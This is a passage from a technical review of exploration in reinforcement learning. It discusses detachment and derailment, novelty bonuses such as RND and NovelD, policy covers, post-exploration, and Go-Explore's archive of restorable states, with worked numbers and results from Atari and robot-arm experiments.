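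The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the same two causes, a distant intrinsic reward and catastrophic forgetting. It adds that an agent has trouble keeping an accurate value for a distant area it no longer visits.

Detachment can also happen without a second maze. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that an agent can use up the bonus around a frontier without ever taking the actions that lead beyond it. The bonus is attached only to states the agent has already observed, so a room behind a closed door gives no bonus until the agent has gone in.

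### Estimating novelty on video input

On Atari the agent can't simply count visits, so the bonus depends on an estimate of novelty, such as the pseudo-counts that Bellemare and colleagues derived from a density model.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no density model. It uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random parameters and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to output the same numbers. The bonus is the predictor's error, which is small on familiar screens and usually large on new kinds of screen.

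The prediction error works as a rough inverse visit count only if the predictor retains what it has learned. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) found that predictors of this kind forget too, even in the standard set-up where every episode starts in the same place. When a predictor forgets, its error rises again in places the agent has already visited, so they look new. The paper proposes dividing the environment into fragments and training a separate predictor for each. This method outperformed the baseline in environments whose parts differ from one another.

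These bonuses produced most of the early progress on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) reported that the best agents with intrinsic reward had averaged around 11,500 points, more than twice the human average, with a maximum of 17,500. One of these methods completed the first level in 10% of its runs. On Pitfall, such agents had still scored no points unless they used human demonstrations or were tested in a deterministic environment.

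It is less clear how much of this progress came from better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, which combines improvements to DQN. The newer bonuses gave no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues classed as hard to explore. On easier games, they sometimes did worse than ε-greedy exploration.

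This is consistent with the idea that all such bonuses share a weakness, such as detachment, that a better novelty estimate can't remove. But it also means that scores from different papers are weak evidence about exploration unless the papers use the same learning algorithm.

### Regrowing bonuses and replay buffers

The most obvious remedy is to let the bonus recover over time, as Sutton's 1990 algorithm Dyna-Q+ does. In its textbook form, the bonus for an action is κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, the bonus is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 1 after a million. In the two-maze example, a million steps in the East maze would restore the corridor's full bonus, and the agent could relearn the route in a few dozen tries.

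Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) object that this process can repeat endlessly. The agent uses up the regrown bonus in the West maze while the bonus in the East maze recovers, then drifts east and forgets the West maze again. This objection is an argument rather than an experimental result. The alternation wastes time but still makes progress if the agent gets a little further on each return, and it makes no progress if the agent always leaves at about the same point.

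A second remedy is to reduce forgetting with a replay buffer, which stores past experience so that the network can keep training on samples of it, including routes the agent no longer takes. Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) accept that this could prevent detachment in theory. They argue that in practice the buffer would have to be large enough to keep data about the abandoned frontier until the agent needs them, and that large buffers make training less stable.

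DQN's replay buffer kept the last million steps. With one action every four frames, a run of two billion frames contains 500 million steps, so a buffer of that size holds only the latest 0.2% of the run. The agent's experience of the West maze would be gone from the buffer after a million steps elsewhere. Standard versions of algorithms such as PPO keep no long-term buffer.

### Novelty within an episode

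A third approach rewards novelty within the current episode as well as novelty across all of training. The within-episode bonus resets each episode, so an agent that has crossed a corridor 10,000 times still receives that bonus in full when it first crosses the corridor in a new episode. The agent therefore always has an incentive to follow the route, and it can relearn the route step by step if its network has forgotten it.

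However, the within-episode bonus also rewards the agent again for visiting familiar places near the start. The Never Give Up algorithm therefore combines it with a second bonus that shrinks over the whole of training. It also learns many action-value functions at the same time, each with a different balance between intrinsic reward and the game's own reward.

Agent57, its successor, learns during training which of these value functions earns the highest total reward, and trains them more stably. It ran for 100 billion frames, about 53 years of play at 60 frames a second, and beat the average human on all 57 Atari games of the standard benchmark.

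Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with those of Go-Explore, which stores an archive of visited states instead of giving a bonus for novelty. They limited the comparison to eleven games that were hard to explore or on which earlier agents had not matched humans.

| Game | Average human | Agent57 | Go-Explore | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 9,352 | 43,791 | Go-Explore |
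| Centipede | 12,017 | 412,848 | 1,422,628 | Go-Explore |
| Berzerk | 2,630 | 61,508 | 197,376 | Go-Explore |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 79,717 | 95,756 | Go-Explore |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −4,203 | −3,660 | Go-Explore |
| Bowling | 160 | 251 | 260 | Go-Explore |
| Freeway | 30 | 33 | 34 | Go-Explore |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 18,756 | 6,954 | Agent57 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 19,214 | 7,588 | Agent57 |
| Solaris | 12,326 | 44,200 | 19,671 | Agent57 |
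| Venture | 1,187 | 2,628 | 2,281 | Agent57 |

Go-Explore was ahead on seven of the eleven games, though only barely on Bowling and Freeway. Unlike Agent57, it faced sticky actions, and it used 30 billion frames per game (40 billion for Solaris). But this version of Go-Explore could reload saved emulator states during exploration, which Agent57 did not do.

Agent57's result on Pitfall is the most directly relevant to detachment. Agent57 used intrinsic reward and no archive, and it scored nearly three times the human average on a game where agents with earlier bonuses had earned nothing. However, it differed from those agents in its bonus, value functions, training time and test conditions, so the result doesn't show that within-episode novelty caused the improvement.

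### Bonuses at the edge of the explored region

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, changed the place where the agent earns its bonus. Their method, which they later published under the name NovelD, pays the agent only when it steps from a familiar state into a less familiar one:

bonus = max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0),

where s is the old state, s′ is the new one, and N is the number of visits. In practice the method uses RND's prediction error in place of 1/N. It also pays for a state only on the first visit within an episode, because otherwise the agent could collect the bonus by stepping back and forth across the boundary.

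The formula removes a preference for long routes. With an ordinary bonus of 1/N, the first pass through a corridor of 40 cells earns 40 points and the tenth still earns 4. If the agent has seen only the first three cells of another corridor, once each, a second visit to them would earn 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 points. Ignoring discounting, each of the first 26 passes through the long corridor earns more than 1.5 points, even though the agent has seen all of it after the first. During those passes, the policy trains almost entirely on the long corridor.

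If the visit counts fall steadily towards the far end of a route, the intermediate terms of the boundary bonus cancel, leaving a total of 1/N(last) − 1/N(first). This total can never exceed 1, however long the route is, so the agent has about the same incentive to extend every route and keeps practising all of them.

If this works, it prevents detachment by keeping the agent from abandoning a frontier, but it doesn't help much once the agent has left. In the two-maze example, the step onto a frontier cell with four visits gives a bonus of about 0.25, but the steps along the corridor give none because all its cells are equally familiar. An agent that had forgotten the corridor would get even less guidance there than from an ordinary bonus.

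Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on four corridors of 40, 10, 30 and 10 cells that began at the same state. The agents received no reward other than the bonus, and the visit shares are averages over four runs. An agent with an ordinary count-based bonus made 60% of its visits to the 40-cell corridor and 7% to the second. With RND, over 99% of visits went to the two 10-cell corridors, and in most runs the agent stayed almost entirely in one corridor. With the boundary bonus, based on exact counts, each corridor received 23% to 27% of visits.

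They also observed a version of the endless repetition that Ecoffet and colleagues predicted for bonuses that grow back. In a grid world with seven rooms in a row, RND's higher bonus shifted back and forth between neighbouring rooms. As the agent explored one room, the bonus there fell below that of the previous room, so the agent went back. The RND agent was still stuck in the fifth room after about ten million steps, whereas the agent with the boundary bonus had visited all seven rooms within five million.

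The method also solved the 12 most difficult tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and obstacles, within 120 million steps. On six of them, every other method tested scored zero. Part of the gain came from the first-visit rule alone. With that rule added, RND solved two tasks that plain RND had failed, but it still failed on two harder ones.

The results for Montezuma's Revenge are preliminary and not averaged over several runs. The method reached about 10,000 points after two billion frames, compared with about 6,700 for RND. Like other novelty bonuses, it can reward an agent for watching something random, such as a screen of static, because the images never become familiar.

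### Keeping old policies

If forgetting is half of the problem, an algorithm can store what the network would otherwise overwrite. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, keep a growing set of past policies, which they call a policy cover. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The algorithm runs the stored policies to measure which states they reach together.
2. It sets a high bonus for states and actions that the set seldom reaches.
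3. It trains a new policy on this bonus and the task's reward. Training episodes start with one of the stored policies, which runs for a random number of steps before the new policy takes over.
4. It adds the new policy to the set.

In the two-maze example, the policy that could reach the western frontier stays in the set, unchanged by later training in the East maze. The agent doesn't have to relearn the route, so it doesn't need a bonus in the corridor.

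Convergence proofs for policy gradients had to assume that training episodes have some chance of starting in every relevant state. The method also meets this condition, because the agent runs its old policies to reach those states. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for tasks with a finite number of states, the number of samples the method needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows polynomially with the number of states and actions and the length of the task. Policy-gradient methods without such exploration can need exponentially many samples.

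Their main experiment was a task with two combination locks. The agent's first action determines which lock it enters. Each lock is a chain of H steps, and at every step nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end. One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, and the agent can't tell at the start which is which. Each correct step also carries a penalty of 1/H, so an agent that follows the immediate rewards learns to enter a dead end as soon as possible. The table gives the share of 20 runs that found the better lock's reward.

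| Method | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At H = 15, random actions would open a given lock once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so the RND bonus clearly helped the agent to explore. But the agent succeeded about half the time, as one would expect if it explored one lock to the end and never the other. Maps of the states it visited support this explanation. In the run that Agarwal and colleagues show, the agent reached the end of the lock with the smaller reward, its policy quickly became almost deterministic, and it did not go back to explore the other lock. The policies in PC-PG's set together covered both locks almost evenly.

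PC-PG has to store and run many networks, although it drops policies that add nothing to the set's coverage. Results on a small task with a simple input are also weak evidence of how many policies a game with hundreds of rooms would need.

### Frontier states as goals

SIERL, the algorithm in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026), sends the agent directly to the frontier instead of using an exploration bonus. At the start of each episode, it picks a state near the edge of the explored region as a subgoal. The agent heads there using a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the state to reach as part of its input, and then continues towards the task's real goal.

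To find suitable subgoals, SIERL scores how familiar the whole route to a state is. The score is the product of N/(N + 1) over every state on the route, where N is the number of visits to that state. A frontier cell with four visits, at the end of a corridor of ten cells with 10,000 visits each, scores about 0.80. If the agent had visited each corridor cell only four times, the score would be 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09.

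SIERL discards states with very high scores because the agent knows them too well. Among the rest, it gives some preference to more familiar states, which the agent can probably reach. Becoming familiar with the route to a frontier therefore doesn't rule out the frontier itself. The calculation relies on a record of all the agent's past experience, so replay buffer size matters here too.

### Evidence for detachment

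The two-maze agent is hypothetical. Ecoffet and colleagues' main evidence for detachment is the success of Go-Explore, which was designed to prevent both detachment and derailment and also differs from earlier agents in other ways. Its high scores show that the combination works, but not how often earlier agents detached. The researchers' analysis of a simulated robot arm comes closer to a direct measurement, but it concerns derailment.

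The corridor and lock experiments come closer to testing for detachment because they record where the agent went, but neither isolates it. The corridor experiment has no external reward that could trap the policy, but it reports only total visits, which don't show whether the agent found a frontier, left it and failed to return. The agent may never have gone far enough into the neglected corridors to find one. The lock experiment has seven rooms in a single row, so the agent's difficulty was continuing forward rather than choosing between frontiers.

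In the lock experiment, the agent abandoned one of two routes just after finding a reward of 2 at the end of the other. Premature convergence would produce the same result as detachment. Removing the rewards at the ends of the locks would help distinguish the two explanations.

A more direct test would record the frontier states an agent finds, then track how many it revisits and after how long. Researchers could also fix one suspected cause at a time. They could restore the bonus on the old route without changing the network to check whether the missing bonus was the obstacle, or run a saved copy of the old policy without changing the bonus to check whether forgetting was the obstacle. SIERL's evaluation includes part of such a test because it measures whether the agent can reach the main goal and also arbitrary states, which a detached agent should struggle to reach.

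Reports that agents fail to return are also ambiguous about the cause. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (2022) notes that agents with intrinsic motivation had difficulty returning to promising states they had already visited. It attributes this to a single "detachment-derailment" problem, in which the decisions that led to a promising state look less novel in the next episode, so the agent tries others. But an agent may also fail to return when the bonus at the frontier is still high and its network still encodes the route, because one random action along the way can stop it.

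## Derailment: exploratory noise that prevents a return

Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) define derailment as a failure to return to a state the agent has already visited, caused by the algorithm's own exploration mechanism. Unlike an algorithm that has detached from a frontier, a derailed agent still tries to return.

An agent finds the most distant states only by returning to the edge of what it has explored and trying something new there. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, derailment hampers this in two ways. The agent may fail to return, or researchers may reduce the randomness so much to help it return that it hardly explores once it arrives.

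### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose the route to a frontier takes 100 steps, the agent has learned all of them, and any other action on the way ends the episode. Let ε be the probability that the agent does not take the learned action at a given step. (In an ε-greedy agent, this probability is slightly below the nominal ε because a random choice sometimes matches the learned action.) The agent completes the route with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰. In the 100 steps after it arrives, it takes 100ε exploratory actions on average.

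| ε | Episodes that complete the route | Exploratory actions in the next 100 steps | Average per episode, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 10 | 0.0003 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 5 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0 on the way, 1 after arrival | 100% | 100 | 100 |

The average in the last column is proportional to ε(1 − ε)^L for a route of L steps, and is highest at ε = 1/(L + 1). With L = 100, the best setting is about 0.01, and even then the agent averages about one exploratory action beyond the route every three episodes. An agent that follows the route exactly and then acts at random takes about 270 times as many.

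The best possible result is also inversely proportional to distance. For a route of 500 steps, the best ε is about 0.002, and the average drops to 0.07. These routes are short. At one action every four frames, 100 steps of an Atari game last less than seven seconds.

The gap widens when the agent has to try several new actions in a row to discover anything. With a constant ε, the chance that it completes the 100-step route and then takes three exploratory actions in a row is at most about 1 in 780,000, which it reaches when ε is about 0.03.

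The assumption that every departure is fatal is a worst case. If only one departure in five ends the episode and the others are harmless, an ε of 0.05 has the same effect as an ε of 0.01 in the table, and the agent completes the return 37% of the time. Derailment should therefore be severe on a narrow ledge above a pit and mild in an open room, where the agent can step back.

### Reducing the noise during training

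Researchers often anneal ε, starting training with a high value and reducing it gradually. At ε = 0.1, the agent in the example completes its route about once in 38,000 episodes, and at 0.05 about once in 170. It arrives regularly only when ε has fallen to around 0.01, and by then it takes about one exploratory action per 100 steps. For the 500-step route, ε has to fall to 0.002 before the agent arrives 37% of the time.

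Annealing therefore concentrates exploration near the start of the environment. While ε is high, the agent tries many actions but seldom gets far. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that once ε is low enough for the agent to get far, it explores little, and that this affects the most distant states most, even though it has explored them least.

Running many copies of the agent with different values of ε doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, no constant value gives more than 0.37 exploratory actions per episode beyond the route, so no mixture of them can either. The noise has to change within the episode, from low in familiar places to high in unfamiliar ones.

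### Stochastic policies and the entropy bonus

An agent that samples its actions from a learned policy could, in principle, make this change by itself. Training would make the policy nearly deterministic along the familiar route, while in a new place, where training has not favored any action, the policy would spread its probability evenly.

Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that neural networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. They point to image classifiers, which ideally would give every category the same probability for an image unlike anything in their training data, but which often name one category with great confidence. By analogy, a policy network is likely to be confident in rooms it has never seen, so the agent explores little where it should explore most. The analogy is plausible because training adjusts a policy only on the states the agent visits, but the evidence comes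 from image classification, and researchers could measure the overconfidence of policies at a frontier directly.

An entropy bonus counters overconfidence, but it applies with the same weight at every step of an episode. If the weight is too high, the agent derails on the way, and if it is too low, the agent doesn't explore after it arrives. Even a small amount of entropy can derail the agent on a long route. A policy that gives the correct action a probability of 97% at every step has less than a 5% chance of completing a 100-step route without a deviation.

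Discounting makes a single weight even harder to choose. With a fixed weight τ, the best policy for a single decision is the softmax of the rewards divided by τ. Suppose each step of the route offers four actions, three of which end the episode with no reward, and the route ends in a reward. For the correct action to have a probability of 99% at the last step, the reward must be about 5.7 times τ. A hundred steps earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99, the correct action is worth at most 37% of the reward, so the same formula gives it a probability of at most 73%.

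The policy is thus least reliable at the beginning of the route, where a mistake can keep the agent from reaching the rest of it. A designer could make the first steps reliable by cutting τ to about a third, but this would also reduce the randomness at the frontier. One version of Go-Explore avoids this compromise by raising the policy's entropy only when the agent stops making progress.

### The robot-arm experiment

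Ecoffet and colleagues looked for derailment in a robotics task as well as in games. In a realistic simulation, a Fetch robot's arm has to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves. Two of the shelves are behind latched doors, which the robot must open to reach them. The agent receives a reward only when the object is on the shelf chosen as the target for that run.

Grasping is hard to learn even without shelves and doors. Roboticists often simplify it by restricting the arm to positions from which a grasp is likely, but Ecoffet and colleagues left all nine joints free to move independently through their full range. The agent sets nine continuous numbers 12.5 times per second of simulated time.

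They first checked that the task was hard to explore by training PPO without any added exploration mechanism, in five runs per shelf. After a billion frames per run, about two and a half years of simulated time, none of the 20 runs had received a reward.

The more informative comparison was with PPO plus an intrinsic reward. This control agent used the same grouping of states as Go-Explore. A group, or cell, records:

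- the position of the gripper, to the nearest cube with sides of half a metre;
- whether the gripper is touching the object with one finger or grasping it with both;
- whether the object is in the target shelf;
- for shelves with doors, the approximate positions of the door and its latch.

The control received a bonus of 1/√n for entering a cell, where n is the number of episodes in which it had entered that cell. It therefore had the same information as Go-Explore about what counts as new. Each episode ended after 300 steps, or 24 seconds, which was ample time to complete the task and kept the agent from wasting long periods after knocking the object out of reach.

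Ecoffet and colleagues ran the control ten times for each shelf, for two billion frames per run. The control never found a reward and discovered only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore did. It received intrinsic reward for touching the object but did not learn to grasp it reliably, and most of the cells it missed require the robot to hold and lift the object.

Go-Explore needed 20 million frames, a hundredth of the control's budget, to find successful trajectories in all 200 of its runs, 50 per shelf. It repeatedly reloaded a saved simulator state and took 30 random actions from there. Reloading rules out derailment because the agent takes no actions on the way back. After a lucky grasp, later attempts could start from that state, whereas the control had to reproduce the grasp from the beginning of each episode.

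The trajectories it found were diverse. In some the robot threw the object onto the shelf, and in others it set the object down gently. To make the behaviour reliable, a second training stage used the trajectories as demonstrations for a neural network.

Ecoffet and colleagues counted a run of this stage as successful if the robot's success rate stayed above 98.5% for more than 150 consecutive training iterations, or about 20 million frames. Of the 200 runs, 198 (99%) met this standard, each in fewer than two billion frames. The other two, one for each of the bottom shelves, had not met it after three billion. The control earned no reward on this task, even with a frame budget comparable to that of both stages combined.

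### Evidence from visit counts

Comparing Go-Explore with the control doesn't show why the control failed, since the two methods differ in several ways. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore examined how often the control reached three stages of the task: touching the object with one finger of the gripper, grasping it with both, and lifting it. For derailment to explain the failure, the agent must have discovered the grasp but been unable to reproduce it.

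In every control run they analysed, the agent had discovered both touching and grasping, but in 18 of the 20 runs the count for grasping was at most a tenth of the count for touching. In the other two, the counts were closer, but the difficulty seemed to have moved to the next stage. In one of these runs the agent never lifted the object, and in the other it lifted the object less than a tenth as often as it grasped it.

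The agent had grasped the object in every run, so it did not fail for lack of a first success. Detachment is also a poor explanation, because the agent had not used up the incentive to return. The cells it rarely revisited often had some of the lowest counts, and therefore some of the highest bonuses.

However, because the bonus is 1/√n, a cell with a tenth as many visits as another gives only about 3.2 times the bonus. If a grasp takes many failed attempts, or if failed attempts push the object away, the agent may collect more bonus by touching the object and moving the gripper elsewhere.

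The counts would probably differ somewhat even without noise, because the robot usually touches the object before it grasps it, and there are many more ways to touch an object than to hold it. But an agent that had learned to grasp in most of its episodes would have closed much of this gap over two billion frames, so the tenfold difference suggests that the agent never mastered grasping.

But an agent that learned the skill and then spoiled it with exploratory noise could produce the same counts as an agent that never learned it. Because PPO discards each batch of data after a few passes, a rare accidental grasp may change the network too little to produce another. This would be a failure of learning, and removing the noise from the policy would not fix it.

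Running the trained control without action noise would separate the two explanations. If the robot then grasped the object reliably, noise was the obstacle; otherwise, it had not learned to grasp. A further experiment could keep PPO and its noise but train the network repeatedly on the few successful grasps, to test whether that alone closes the gap.

Ecoffet and colleagues are similarly cautious in their conclusion, describing the counts as a sign of "possible derailment". The visit counts also come from only five control runs per shelf, although the Methods section describes ten. A pattern in 18 of 20 runs is unlikely to be chance, but the other 20 runs aren't included.

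### Exploring after arrival

Go-Explore's success also does not show how much it gains from exploring after a return. Ecoffet and colleagues compared it with other algorithms but did not test one algorithm with and without this feature. Yang, Moerland and colleagues ran that test, called an ablation, in *First Go, then Post-Explore* (2023).

Yang and colleagues' agents choose a goal from the states they have already visited and try to reach it using a goal-conditioned policy. Most methods of this kind explore only on the way to the goal. When the agent arrives, the episode ends or the agent picks another goal. In Yang and colleagues' version, the agent takes random actions after arriving, which they call post-exploration. Any new states it finds become possible goals for later episodes, so the explored region grows outwards.

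The experiments tested the idea in five small environments. Three came from MiniGrid: FourRooms, which has four connected rooms, and LavaCrossing and LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava. In these three, the agent stored its values in a table. The other two were continuous control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, where neural networks trained by DDPG replaced the table. In FetchReach a robot arm moves its gripper to a target point, and in PointUMaze a point robot moves through a U-shaped maze. Each curve averages five runs in the grids and ten in the control tasks.

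The test measured how well the agent could reach any state in the environment with exploration switched off. Yang and colleagues plotted performance against the total number of steps, including those spent on post-exploration, so the comparison accounted for the extra actions. Post-exploration improved performance in all five environments, but they presented the results only as learning curves and did not quantify the improvement.

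Maps of the visited states in FourRooms show that after 200,000 training steps, the agent without post-exploration had spent most of its time near its starting room and had barely entered the farthest one. The agent with post-exploration had covered the first three rooms thoroughly and begun exploring the fourth.

In the two control tasks, agents with and without post-exploration performed about equally at the beginning and end of training, but post-exploration helped in between. Yang and colleagues suggest that it can't help at first because the agent doesn't yet reach its goals, and that it stops helping once the agent discovers the whole environment. They expect a more lasting benefit in environments with many bottlenecks, where an agent without post-exploration might never see everything.

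The comparison shows the value of exploring beyond a goal, but it doesn't test derailment directly, because the agent without post-exploration stops when it reaches the goal. An agent with an ordinary intrinsic reward doesn't stop there and may continue past the frontier.

In the earlier *When to Go, and When to Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested noise during the return more directly by varying ε from 0 to 1 on the way to the goal, with and without post-exploration. In FourRooms, post-exploration mattered much more than the choice of ε, except at ε = 1. In this most extreme form of derailment, every action on the way was random, the agent hardly ever reached its goal, and post-exploration no longer gave any advantage.

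Moderate noise did little harm. In FourRooms, an ε of 0.1 or 0.3 even improved performance somewhat over no noise, as did 0.1 in LavaCrossing. In LavaGap, a very small environment, noise on the way brought no overall gain. These results fit the earlier arithmetic, since routes in small grids are short and most wrong steps in a room without lava are easy to reverse. They also mean that noise on the way has some value, and that removing it is most justified when routes are long and mistakes are fatal.

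Yang and colleagues (2022) also tested when and for how long an agent should explore after reaching a goal. In one variant, the agent explored with probability (1/n)^β, where n is the number of times it had visited the goal and β sets how fast the probability falls. After 100 visits, an agent with β = 0.05 still explores 79% of the time, compared with 1% for β = 1. In FourRooms, small values (0.01 and 0.05) slightly outperformed exploring after every arrival, because they save steps that would probably find nothing new. A value of 1 hurt performance, and progress almost stopped near the end of training.

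They compared exploring for a fixed number of steps with exploring for a number proportional to the length of the route. The proportional rule reflects the idea that an agent should make more use of a place that took more steps to reach. In FourRooms, exploring for 80% of the route's length performed about as well as exploring for a fixed 20 steps and used far fewer exploratory steps in total.

Post-exploration also helped, though less, when the environment never reset and the agent chose each new goal from wherever it was. In that setting, an agent without post-exploration keeps moving after it reaches a goal, but its next goal usually leads it back to familiar areas.

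All of these agents explored with random actions after arriving, which works in a small grid or a simple control task. Yang and colleagues (2023) note that random actions would fail with a more complex body. A humanoid robot that acts at random will never stand up properly, let alone walk into a new area, even if it can reliably return to the place where it fell.

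## The archive-and-return loop of Go-Explore

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited and, in its best-known form, reloads one of them from a saved copy of the game before it explores further. It therefore does not need a policy that remembers the way to a frontier or can get there without failing. This search, which Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) call the exploration phase, uses no neural network. It produces action sequences that earn high scores in a deterministic version of the game, and a second phase uses these sequences to train a policy.

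Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) compare the search to lighting a house. An agent with intrinsic reward carries a flashlight, whose narrow beam moves on and may never come back to a half-searched room. Go-Explore turns on the lights in one room, then in the rooms next to it, until the whole house is lit.

### Four steps

The archive starts with a single entry, the first state of the game. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

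1. It picks an entry from the archive at random, with a preference for entries it has seen rarely.
2. It restores the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console, to the state saved in that entry.
3. It takes 100 random actions from there. Each action repeats the previous one with 95% probability.
4. It groups the states it meets into cells. If a cell is new, it adds an entry to the archive. If the archive already has the cell, it overwrites the entry when the new route is better.

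The archive remedies detachment because its entries stay available however long the search spends elsewhere. Restoring a saved state prevents derailment and removes the need to compromise on how noisy a policy should be.

Premature convergence can't occur in its usual form during this phase, because there is no policy that could settle on a rewarding behaviour. Under the general selection rule of 2021, the algorithm uses the score only to compare two routes to the same cell, not to choose where to search next.

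### Selecting a cell

In the 2021 version, each cell has the weight

W = 1/√(C + 1),

where C is the number of exploration steps in which the algorithm has seen the cell. One exploration step is one run of random actions, and a cell counts once per run even if the agent passes through it several times. The probability of selecting a cell is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

If an archive holds three cells that the algorithm has seen 0, 3 and 99 times, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. These add up to 1.6, so the algorithm selects the cells with probabilities of 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. In practice, only the starting state has a count of 0, and only before the first run, because the run that discovers a cell also counts as seeing it. A new cell therefore starts with C = 1 and a weight of 0.71. With counts of 1, 3 and 99, the probabilities are about 54%, 38% and 8%.

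The weight has almost the same form as the intrinsic reward 1/√n. But a low weight on a corridor's cells does no harm, because the algorithm can start at the corridor's far end without passing through them.

In the two-maze example, suppose the search has left ten frontier cells in the West maze, each with C = 4, and has since explored 1,000 cells of the East maze until each has C = 99. The frontier cells have a total weight of about 4.5 and the East maze cells 100, so about 4% of selections go to the frontier. The algorithm selects 100 cells at a time and explores from them in parallel, so around four of the next 100 runs start at the frontier, whereas the detached agent needed a million random tries to get through the corridor.

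This protection weakens as the archive grows. With 100,000 well-explored cells in the East maze, only about one selection in 2,200 would go to the western frontier. The search would still return there, but it would spend most of its effort on places with little left to find.

The 2019 version used a different rule, with constants that Ecoffet and colleagues tuned separately for each game. For Montezuma's Revenge with cells made from screen images, the score of a cell was, apart from a negligible constant,

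1 + 0.1/√(chosen + 0.001) + 0.3/√(seen + 0.001),

where "chosen" is the number of times the algorithm has started from the cell and "seen" is the number of times it has met the cell during exploration. A new cell that it has seen once and never chosen scores about 4.5. After one selection and a second sighting, the score drops to about 1.3, and a cell with 10 selections and 99 sightings scores 1.06. The rule therefore gave every new cell an early try and otherwise chose almost evenly. The 2019 paper reports that preferring promising cells worked better than choosing evenly in preliminary experiments, but it doesn't give the data.

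### Returning by restoring the game

The simplest way to return to a stored state is to replay the actions that first led there. This works because the exploration phase runs the emulator deterministically, without sticky actions. The emulator can also save and reload its complete internal state, which makes the replay unnecessary.

Restoring states instead of replaying routes saves many frames. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge with image cells, the runs that completed the first level needed 640 million frames on average. Replaying each route from the start of the game would have raised that to about 33 billion. The saving grows as routes get longer. A full exploration run on Pitfall took four billion frames with restoring and would have taken over a trillion with replay.

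Resets of this kind are possible only in a simulator, and researchers dispute whether results that depend on them are comparable with those of agents that don't use them. Go-Explore can also return to archived states with a goal-conditioned policy, which takes more computation.

### Random actions and stepping stones

A run of random actions ends early if the episode does. Repeating the previous action with high probability keeps the agent moving in one direction for longer. An agent that steps left or right independently at random is typically about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps. If it instead repeats its last step with 95% probability and otherwise picks a direction at random, the typical distance is about 56. For the robot arm, where runs lasted 30 actions, Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) used a 90% chance of repetition.

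Random actions are the weakest form of exploration described so far, but they work here because the archive saves partial progress. In the earlier task where an agent must choose correctly between two actions 100 times in a row, random play succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If the archive gains a new entry after every ten correct choices, the agent needs about 1,024 attempts to get from one entry to the next, and about 10,000 in total. Even if only one run in twenty started from the newest entry, the total would be about 200,000.

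A single success is enough at each stage, as it was with the robot arm's grasp. But the algorithm never learns a skill, so if the same kind of obstacle appears in 50 rooms, it has to get past each one by luck. The published version of the 2021 paper notes that the method assumes random actions are likely enough to reach new cells, and that more complex problems may need a trained policy for the exploration step as well.

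### Adding and overwriting entries

Each entry in the archive holds the full sequence of actions from the start of the game to the cell, the saved emulator state, the score so far and the length of the route. When the agent reaches a known cell by another route, the algorithm replaces the entry if the new route has a higher score, or the same score and fewer actions.

In the 2019 version, a replacement also resets the counters that record how often the algorithm has chosen the cell. A better route may lead to a slightly different state in the same cell, and the algorithm should explore from that state too. The count of how often the cell has been seen does not reset, because otherwise a known cell with an improved route would look newly discovered.

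A better route to one cell doesn't improve the stored routes to cells beyond it. If the algorithm knows a route through cell B to cell C and then finds a shorter route to B, it can't just join the new beginning to the old ending, because the two routes may reach B in slightly different states and the remaining actions may fail from the new state. It has to find the better route to C by exploring from B again.

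Overwriting can also discard a useful state. Suppose cells record only the room and the player's position, and the player holds one key that opens either of two doors. The agent uses it on the left door, earns points and walks back through the room. Because its score is now higher, the archive replaces the states stored for the positions it crosses with states that lack the key. The search may have to find the key again before it can try the right door. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling argued in *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) that detachment remains a problem in the exploration phase, and they looked for a grouping in which different states don't compete for the same entry.

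### Cells from screen images

Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells so that the archive doesn't fill with near-duplicates. Otherwise, a flickering torch or an enemy one pixel to the left would count as a new screen. The 2019 version converts the screen to greyscale and shrinks it from 160 × 210 pixels to 11 × 8, so each of the 88 new pixels is the average of about 380 original ones. It then rounds these averages to eight levels of grey. Two screens belong to the same cell if all 88 values match.

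This procedure contains no explicit knowledge of the game, but Ecoffet and colleagues chose its settings by testing many combinations on Montezuma's Revenge itself. The settings matter because the size of the cells has to suit what 100 random actions can reach. In the two-action task, if cells were so coarse that the next new one was 30 correct choices away, only one run in a billion would find it. If they were so fine that almost every frame fell in a new cell, the archive would outgrow the computer's memory, and each entry would get only a few tries.

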